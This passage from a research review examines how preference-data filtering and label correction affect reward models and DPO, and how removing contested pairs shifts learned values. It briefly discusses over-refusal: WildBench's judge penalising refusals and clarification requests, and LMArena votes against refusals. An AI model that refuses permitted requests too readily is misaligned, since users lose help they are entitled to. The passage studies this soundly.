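The results were better when the starting model had already learned to follow instructions. MixDPO then scored about 29% with either ratings or reward-model scores, compared with 19.5% for plain DPO. Using a gentler loss on near-ties seems sound, but a developer can learn little from these results about where to set the cutoff between easy pairs and near-ties.

### What counts as hard

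The studies often differ on which pairs count as hard. Lin and colleagues ignore the sign of the reward difference, so a pair with Δ = −4 counts as easy, even though the model gives the rejected response a much higher reward than the chosen one. Qi and colleagues keep the sign and would place the same pair among the hardest. A method that keeps only large absolute differences and one that keeps only the lowest signed differences could both select this pair.

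What the scoring model has learned also matters. On HH-RLHF, the Fudan group found that training on the 20% of pairs with the lowest estimated strength produced a reward model that did worse than guessing. Lin and colleagues mention a similar failure when they started with the pairs that had the smallest differences. Yet Qi and colleagues got a usable reward model from the hardest 10% of Anthropic's data. One plausible reason is that the first two groups scored pairs with reward models trained on the labels being judged. If a model has trained on a label and still ranks the pair the other way, the label probably contradicts the labels on many similar pairs. Qi and colleagues used an outside model, which may disagree with a correct label because of its own mistakes. They also tested on RewardBench, while the other two groups tested on held-out HH-RLHF pairs.

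*Less is More* (2025) compares measures of how clear a pair is. Implicit reward differences from models with 1 and 3 billion parameters were strongly correlated with each other but only weakly correlated with the scores of an external reward model. Some pairs had a large positive difference by one measure and a strongly negative one by the other. Even two reward models with similar RewardBench scores could disagree about whether a pair was clear. Pang and colleagues found more agreement on UltraFeedback, where differences in rating were positively correlated with differences in reward, but MixDPO still scored half as well with one as with the other.

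*Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for LLM Alignment?* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, ICML 2025) combines two margins to rate each preference pair. The explicit margin comes from a separate reward model and shows how far apart the scores of the two responses should be. The implicit margin shows how far apart the language model being trained already puts them. The paper's measure, alignment potential, is the gap between the two margins. A pair with an explicit margin of 3 and an implicit margin of 0.2 has high potential. The potential would be low if the implicit margin were already 2.8, because the model would have little left to learn from the pair, or if the explicit margin were only 0.3, because there would be little to learn in the first place.

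This removes much of the apparent conflict, because the most useful pair is easy for a good judge but hard for the current model. Huang and colleagues report that combining the two margins works better than using either alone, across several base models and training objectives. However, the measure also gives high potential to pairs that the separate reward model gets confidently wrong, if the language model hasn't yet learned the same mistake. *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment* also concludes that a pair's value depends on the model being trained. It combines two model-dependent scores because their errors partly cancel out.

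### Correcting hard pairs instead of discarding them

If wrong labels are the main problem with hard pairs, a developer could try to find and correct them. *RMO* (Ru, Huang and Zhang, 2026) removes a pair if the starting model disagrees with its label and a model trained on the full data disagrees more strongly. Training is more likely to move the model towards a correct label, so this rule should keep hard pairs that are labelled correctly. The method is also meant to remove many pairs with small differences, but the formula in the paper would keep those and remove pairs with large differences. RMO makes two other changes to DPO, so its gain of 3.4 points in length-adjusted win rate doesn't measure the effect of the filter alone.

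*Skywork-Reward-V2* corrects labels on a far larger scale. Its developers collected 40 million pairs from public datasets and curated them in two stages:

1. Over eight rounds, annotators checked labels with the help of search engines, code execution and language models. The developers found verified pairs that their current reward model got wrong or was unsure about, and looked for similar unverified pairs. Language models labeled those, using related human-verified examples as a guide.
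2. The developers trained a second, "gold" reward model only on the human-verified pairs. Together with the best reward model from the first stage, it decided which of the remaining labels to keep and which to flip.

To test the second stage, the developers asked people to judge random samples of kept and flipped pairs.

| Models used to check labels | People agree with kept labels | People agree with flipped labels |
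|---|---|---|
| Two older Skywork reward models | 71% | 60% |
| Best reward model from the first stage | 78% | 79% |
| Gold reward model | 84% | 88% |
| Best and gold models together | 86% | 92% |

Agreement of 92% means that people judged the original label wrong on nearly all the flipped pairs. With the older models, four in ten flips would have replaced a right label with a wrong one. By the earlier formula, the average push on a pair at Δ = 0 would be 0.42 if 92% of the labels were right and 0.10 if 60% were.

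The benchmark results follow the same pattern. In an early version of the dataset, a reward model trained on the uncurated pairs averaged 72.2% across several benchmarks. Filtering raised this to 79.0%, and adding the flipped pairs raised it to 83.0%. When language models and a reward model checked the labels without human guidance, filtering gave 74.2%, and adding the flipped pairs raised it by only 0.3 points.

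How carefully people checked the pairs also mattered. In a separate test, annotators who saw only the conversation and the two responses improved the reward model by 0.4 points, while those who also had guidelines and outside tools improved it by 3.2. This is consistent with many hard pairs containing a real difference that is difficult to see. However, flipping a pair's label still can't represent legitimate disagreement about which response is better.

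The first stage in effect selects hard pairs. A verified pair prompts a search for eight similar ones if the reward model ranks it wrongly, but only one if the model ranks it correctly with 90% confidence. The crucial difference from selecting by reward gap alone is that the developers check the labels before training on them.

### Model size and the difficulty of the test

Label errors may not fully explain the advantage of easy pairs. Wibisono and colleagues found that easy pairs worked better, and their hard pairs were correctly labeled if the oracle they used also supplied the labels. The advantage was largest for small models, which fits Gao and colleagues' finding that larger models can use more of the hard pairs. But model size can't explain the conflicting results for reward models, because Qi and colleagues got good results from hard pairs with a model of 2 billion parameters, smaller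 than any that Lin and colleagues used.

Which method scores higher can also depend on the mix of clear and subtle pairs in the test. Suppose a reward model trained on easy pairs correctly ranks 95% of clear pairs and 55% of subtle ones, while a model trained on hard pairs correctly ranks 90% and 65%. If 80% of the test pairs are clear, the first model scores 87% and the second 85%. If only 20% are clear, the first scores 63% and the second 70%.

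The results from Qi and colleagues show a milder version of this. Averaging their reward-model scores over the four main datasets gives:

| Part of RewardBench | Hardest 10% | Random 10% | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 82.6% | 78.8% | 80.1% |
| Harder chat | 69.1% | 61.3% | 65.2% |
| Safety | 80.9% | 76.9% | 78.5% |
| Reasoning | 63.9% | 65.9% | 71.9% |

The hard pairs' advantage over a random sample was twice as large on harder chat as on ordinary chat, so a test of only ordinary chat would have understated it. On reasoning, the hard pairs did worse than a random sample. Most of the reasoning shortfall relative to the full data comes from Skywork, where accuracy fell from 83.5% with all pairs to 61.4% with the hardest 10%. A selection method can gain on one kind of difficult comparison and lose on another, and neither change is visible in the overall score.

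Tests of clear pairs also leave little room for improvement once models are good. Adding the flipped pairs to the training data for Skywork's 8-billion-parameter model raised its accuracy from 97.0% to 97.6% on the easy part of RM-Bench, and from 86.5% to 93.5% on the hard part. Noisy test labels can also hide an improvement, since even a better reward model will score about 50% on pairs whose labels are close to random. A fair comparison of easy and hard training data would need test pairs at every level of difficulty, with labels that people had checked as carefully as Skywork's annotators checked theirs.

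## What removing contested pairs does to the values a reward model learns

Removing contested pairs can raise a reward model's benchmark accuracy, as Nvidia found with its HelpSteer2 filter. It also changes whose judgments the model learns from, which a benchmark of clear-cut pairs can't measure.

Suppose that five annotators compare two responses. Three find A slightly better (+1 each) and two find B much better (−3 each). The training label depends on the rule for combining their votes:

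| Rule | Calculation | Training label |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 3 votes to 2 | A is better |
| Mean of all votes | (3 − 6) / 5 = −0.6 | B is slightly better |
| HelpSteer2-Preference | Most similar three: 1, 1, 1 | A is slightly better, with no sign of a dispute |
| Soft target | 3 / 5 | 60% for A |
| Votes weighted by strength | 3 / (3 + 6) | 33% for A |
| Full consensus | Votes conflict | None (pair removed) |

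These labels are calculated from published rules, not measured in an experiment. Training on the two percentages would push a language model in opposite directions. With a penalty weight of β = 0.5, the soft target multiplies the ideal language model's original odds of writing A rather than B by 2.25, while weighting the votes by strength divides those odds by 4.

The result also depends on the number of annotators. If Nvidia had collected only three of these five votes, its rule would have discarded the pair in nine of the ten possible combinations and recorded a slight preference for A in the tenth.

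A filter based on preference strength has the opposite effect. For Llama 3, Meta kept only pairs rated "better" or "significantly better". Suppose many similar pairs each go to a single annotator, and opinions are divided as in the example. Meta's filter would drop the 60% of pairs labeled "A slightly better" and keep the 40% in which B won clearly. The reward model would train only on labels favoring B, although most annotators preferred A.

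### Exaggerated majorities and missing topics

The strictest agreement filter keeps a pair only if every annotator prefers the same response. Suppose a share p of people prefer A in a large group of similar pairs, and three people judge each pair independently. All three choose A with probability p³ and B with probability (1 − p)³, so the odds in favor of A among the surviving pairs are (p / (1 − p))³. The plain loss sets Δ to the logarithm of the odds, so this filter triples Δ. With n annotators, it multiplies Δ by n.

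| People who prefer A | Pairs that survive | Surviving labels for A | Δ without the filter | Δ with the filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 60% | 28% | 77% | 0.41 | 1.22 |
| 75% | 44% | 96% | 1.10 | 3.30 |
| 90% | 73% | 99.9% | 2.20 | 6.59 |

The filter makes a divided group look much more united than it is, though some disagreement remains because three people who share a view will sometimes judge the same pair. The filter exaggerates the majority more than majority labels do. If 70% of people prefer A, Δ is about 2.5 with the filter, compared with 1.3 with majority labels.

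The filter also reduces the share of the data on topics where people disagree. Suppose that 80% of a dataset consists of factual questions, where people split 95 to 5, and 20% consists of requests that one response answers and the other refuses, where they split 60 to 40. After filtering, these requests make up only 7.5% of the data.

Real datasets probably have topics like these. Zhang and colleagues found that annotators often disagree about refusals, length, format and unclear requests. In one of their contested pairs, the prompt is "What are some acceptable ways to physically discipline your pet?", and one response rejects the idea while the other offers suggestions.

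After such a pair is deleted, the reward model still scores both responses, so it can still favor one of them. It has to extrapolate those scores from pairs on which annotators agreed. Those might include harmless requests, where everyone prefers an answer to a refusal, and plainly dangerous ones, where everyone prefers the refusal. If the pet question is worded like the harmless requests, the model may score the suggestions far above the refusal, even if most annotators preferred the refusal. Deletion can therefore reverse the majority's preference as well as exaggerate it. The available experiments provide only partial evidence of how often this happens.

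### Training on all ratings, a majority or a consensus

The most direct comparison comes from Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate responses to prompts about gender. An uncensored language model wrote the responses, sometimes with instructions to answer as an empathetic person or someone who believes in patriarchy. Each participant rated five responses for toxicity and four other qualities on five-point scales. The 1,761 responses received about three ratings each, and the ratings differed in about 85% of cases.

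The researchers then prepared the toxicity ratings in five ways and used DPO to train seven language models of 1 to 14 billion parameters on each version. GPT-4o-mini scored the toxicity of the trained models' responses from 0 to 1. The table shows the average change in score from before DPO.

| Training data | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Every rating, kept separate | −0.242 |
| Average rating for each response | −0.229 |
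| Most common rating | −0.158 |
| First person's rating only | −0.146 |
| Only responses with unanimous ratings | −0.039 |

Ali and colleagues found that keeping every rating reduced toxicity 53% more than using the most common rating, and about six times as much as requiring full consensus. They conclude that disagreement contains meaningful information and that removing it suppresses minority perspectives.

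The consensus result is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because the filter also removed most of the data. If 85% of responses had conflicting ratings, only about 260 of the 1,761 remained. DPO needs two responses per comparison, so there may have been even fewer usable pairs. A model trained on so little data would probably change less whatever the labels were. Ali and colleagues don't report a comparison with an equally small random sample, which would have shown whether the result came from removing contested responses or from having less data.

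The middle three rows are easier to compare because each method gives every response one rating. Averaging worked much better than taking the most common rating, which barely beat using the first person's rating. With five possible ratings and about three people, there is often no most common rating, and the researchers broke such ties at random. But averaging doesn't preserve disagreement either, since ratings of 1 and 5 have the same average as two ratings of 3. Averaging may have worked because it reduced random error, in which case we can learn little from the experiment about minority values.

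The outcome measure has a similar limit. The models were trained to be less toxic, so the scores measure how well each method achieved that, but not whether the trained models matched the majority's or the minority's judgment on responses that divided people.

In another experiment in the same study, models trained on women's ratings produced less toxic responses than models trained on men's. The difference was 0.035 on the same scale, less than half the gap between keeping every rating and taking the most common one. Agreement within each demographic group was also low, with a Krippendorff's alpha between 0.33 and 0.44. A filter that removes disagreement would therefore remove many disputes between people of the same gender, ethnicity or politics, as well as disputes between groups.

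### A small change in accuracy can hide a larger one

An experiment with country-specific reward models comes closer to measuring a shift in values. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (Oh, Deepak and colleagues, 2026) used preferences from people in seven countries, including Chile, South Africa and Israel. The researchers started with a "global" reward model trained on broad preference data, then trained a separate version for each country.

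One method gives less weight to a pair when the global model scores the response the person rejected above the one they chose. The weight falls exponentially as the gap between the two scores grows. In the simplest setting, a gap of 2 points gives the pair a weight of 0.14, while a pair whose chosen response scores higher has a weight of 1.

The researchers tested each model on all of its country's test pairs and on a subset of country-specific preferences, meaning those that differ from the global model's. The table shows average accuracy over the seven countries.

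| Training data | All test pairs | Country-specific pairs |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs, equal weight | 62.1% | 27.4% |
| All pairs, less weight on those that contradict the global model | 61.1% | 18.2% |
| Only pairs that contradict the global model | 46.9% | 63.0% |
| Only those pairs, with less weight on the strongest contradictions | 62.7% | 40.6% |

Reducing the weight of contradicting pairs lowered overall accuracy by only 1 point, but it lowered accuracy on country-specific preferences by 9 points, a third of the original score. Accuracy on the remaining test pairs must have risen to make up most of the difference. In South Africa, overall accuracy rose from 61.8% to 64.8% while accuracy on country-specific pairs fell from 25.7% to 17.8%, so a developer who looked only at overall accuracy would have concluded that the weighting helped.

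"Contested" here means that a person disagreed with a model, not that annotators disagreed with each other. The weighting also reduces the influence of these pairs without removing them. The result still matters for developers who clean their data with an existing reward model, because they apply a similar rule. Oh and colleagues caution that a high score on country-specific pairs isn't always desirable, because some of those choices may be errors or extreme views. A possible compromise, shown in the last row, is to concentrate training on the contradicting pairs but give less weight to the most extreme.

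A direct test would train three reward models on a dataset with many votes per pair. The first would train on every pair, the second on all but the contested pairs, and the third on what remains after removing an equal number of pairs at random from the same topics. New annotators would then judge fresh pairs about refusals, length and format. If the second model differed more from the new votes than the third did, the cause would be the loss of contested pairs rather than the smaller dataset.

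### What changes in the labels themselves

Two other studies examine how aggregation and filtering change the labels, without training a reward model on the result. In *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 20 people in Malaysia judged whether responses to locally relevant prompts were acceptable. For each of the 107 prompts, three participants judged the same three responses and could accept as many as they liked.

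The paper uses the date of Malaysia's independence to illustrate the problem. The Federation of Malaya became independent in 1957, but Malaysia, including Sabah and Sarawak, was formed in 1963. Each date makes sense to some people, but a reward model trained with only one marked as the winner would learn to score that date higher.

On 85 of the 107 prompts (79%), at least two responses were acceptable to a majority of the three participants. Chua and colleagues take this as evidence that several valid points of view coexist. Choosing one winner would discard the other acceptable responses.

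Participants accepted 65% of all the responses they judged. If each judgment were random, with an independent 65% chance of "acceptable", two or more responses would win majority support on about 80% of prompts, almost the same as the 79% observed. The 79% therefore mostly reflects how often people accepted responses, and doesn't show that they had different points of view.

Chance and tie-breaking could also explain the finding that picking a single winner makes one response look dominant. The response in position A won on 57 prompts, B on 36 and C on 14, although all three had majority support about equally often. If judgments were random and ties went to the first response listed, A would win about 56 times, B 31 and C 19. The participants' written reasons are better evidence of real differences in outlook, because chance wouldn't produce coherent local or cultural explanations.

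The other study, *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, considers removing annotators instead of pairs. It used PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. Removing the people whose ratings of similar prompts were least consistent reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. The remaining labels were stricter, because the more consistent half of annotators gave harm ratings about 13 points higher than the other half.

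This is good evidence that a filter meant to improve reliability can change the values in the data. The cause is less clear, because someone who rates nearly every prompt close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. The measure may therefore score strict annotators as more consistent even if they aren't more careful. The paper leaves open whether removing inconsistent annotators would improve a reward model.

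### Removing divisive prompts from WildBench

Developers can also exclude divisive prompts from benchmarks. To find such prompts in WildBench, which uses a language model as its judge, Zhang and colleagues averaged their classification model's measure of divisiveness for each prompt over responses from the five highest-ranked models. They then read the 5% of prompts with the highest averages.

Some models complied and others refused on 21 of those 50 prompts (42%), and WildBench's judge preferred the complying response every time. A model asked the user for clarification on 6 of the 8 unclear requests, and it lost in 5 of those 6 cases.

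A model therefore loses points if its developer deliberately chose to have it refuse disputed requests or ask what the user meant. Zhang and colleagues recommend testing general ability only on prompts where people would largely agree. They didn't publish new WildBench rankings without the 21 divisive prompts, so the effect of removing them is unknown. It may be small, since they make up only about 2% of the benchmark.

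Removing disputed requests has fewer drawbacks in a test than in training. A test without them doesn't measure how a model handles them, but a developer can measure that separately. A reward model trained without them will still score responses to such requests, and its scores will affect how the language model behaves. Removing them from a test still has one drawback, because a model that refuses too readily would no longer lose points on those prompts.

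### Arguments for removal

Some contested labels don't reflect a preference. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* looked at 44 cases in which the same person rated an identical prompt and response more than once and gave scores at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. It classified 25 of them as "non-attitudes", where the person had no opinion but had to give an answer. One annotator rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Of the other 19 cases, 14 were opinions formed on the spot, 4 came from apparent confusion about the task, and only 1 reflected a genuine but unsettled preference.

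These proportions apply only to large inconsistencies by the same person, so they don't show how many disagreements between people reflect no real preference. Still, they support removing some judgments. The paper recommends excluding non-attitudes or giving them less weight, while keeping genuine differences. Telling the two apart requires asking the same person again or rewording the question, and repeating a question can miss differences in how people interpret it. If one annotator takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean supportive, both can answer consistently and still disagree, in which case the question needs to be clearer.

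A second argument for removing contested pairs is that they make training less stable. This argument has some merit, because contested pairs make each update noisier. If a share p of people prefer A, the slope of the loss for one randomly chosen vote has a variance of p(1 − p), whatever the value of Δ. The variance is 0.25 for an even split and about 0.05 for a 95% majority. *Two Minds Better Than One* (2025) reports that reward models converge faster on pairs it classifies as robust than on ambiguous ones.

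Slower convergence isn't the same as instability, though. A developer can also reduce the noise without deleting pairs. Training on the share of five votes that each response received, instead of on one vote chosen at random, cuts this variance to a fifth. The argument is therefore strongest when each pair has only one label, but then the developer doesn't know which pairs are contested.

The best argument for removing contested pairs may be that some questions aren't for annotators to settle. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a company that might decide its model must refuse a request if anyone considers complying unsafe. Votes from a few annotators would only interfere with that rule. Coyne argues that designers are free to overrule annotators whose role is to apply the designers' own standards.

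A developer who deletes disputed votes also has to teach the model the policy that should replace them, and relabeling the disputed pairs is one way to do that. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method for finding out what preference datasets reward. Using it, the researchers found that users of LMArena, the public site formerly called Chatbot Arena, tend to vote against refusals, often in favor of toxic content. Relabeling the harmful examples improved safety by 37% with no loss in general performance. The gain came from showing the model which response to prefer. Deleting the same pairs would have removed the votes for toxic content but left the model to learn when to refuse from other examples.

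### Arguments against removal

Removing contested pairs can make minority views almost disappear from the data. Suppose that people split 70 to 30 on a group of similar pairs and that three people judge each one. If the developer keeps only unanimous pairs, the minority's share of the labels falls from 30% to 7%, because the minority loses a much larger proportion of its votes than the majority does.

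The same people can lose out on several qualities at once. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) gives the example of a user who is in the minority on formality, detail and communication style, and so receives answers that are wrong for them in all three ways. If 70% of people hold the majority view on each of three unrelated qualities, only about 34% hold it on all three, so a model that follows every majority would completely suit only those users.

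Coyne notes that majority rule is easier to defend when people who lose one vote have a chance to win others. That defense is weaker for a group that loses on most questions, and weaker still after an agreement filter, because the group's votes no longer show how large the minority was.

This argument assumes that the dissenting votes reflect real views. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026), a study of hate-speech labels, acknowledges that with three annotators per post, a 2–1 split could mean that one annotator misread the post. Its results suggest that majority labels make classifiers overconfident on posts near the boundary between hateful and merely offensive. It presents the extension of this result to reward models as a hypothesis. Zhang and colleagues' finding that reward models assign large reward differences to pairs that annotators disagreed on is consistent with that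 hypothesis, but those models learned from majority labels or from all the votes, so the finding doesn't show what removing contested pairs does.

The other objection is that filtering raises measured agreement simply by removing disagreements, as it did for HelpSteer2. Clearer guidelines can also help people agree, so *The Consensus Trap* (2026) overstates the problem when it says that high agreement scores require developers to remove divergent annotators or labels.

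According to Coyne, agreement is a suitable check on data quality when annotators are applying a company's rules or judging facts, but not when they represent a population, because people in a population really do disagree. A developer who removes contested pairs could publish the agreement score from before the filter and the share of pairs removed from each topic. If the filter removed 5% of pairs about factual questions and 60% of pairs about refusals, outsiders would know that the reward model had to extrapolate more on refusals.
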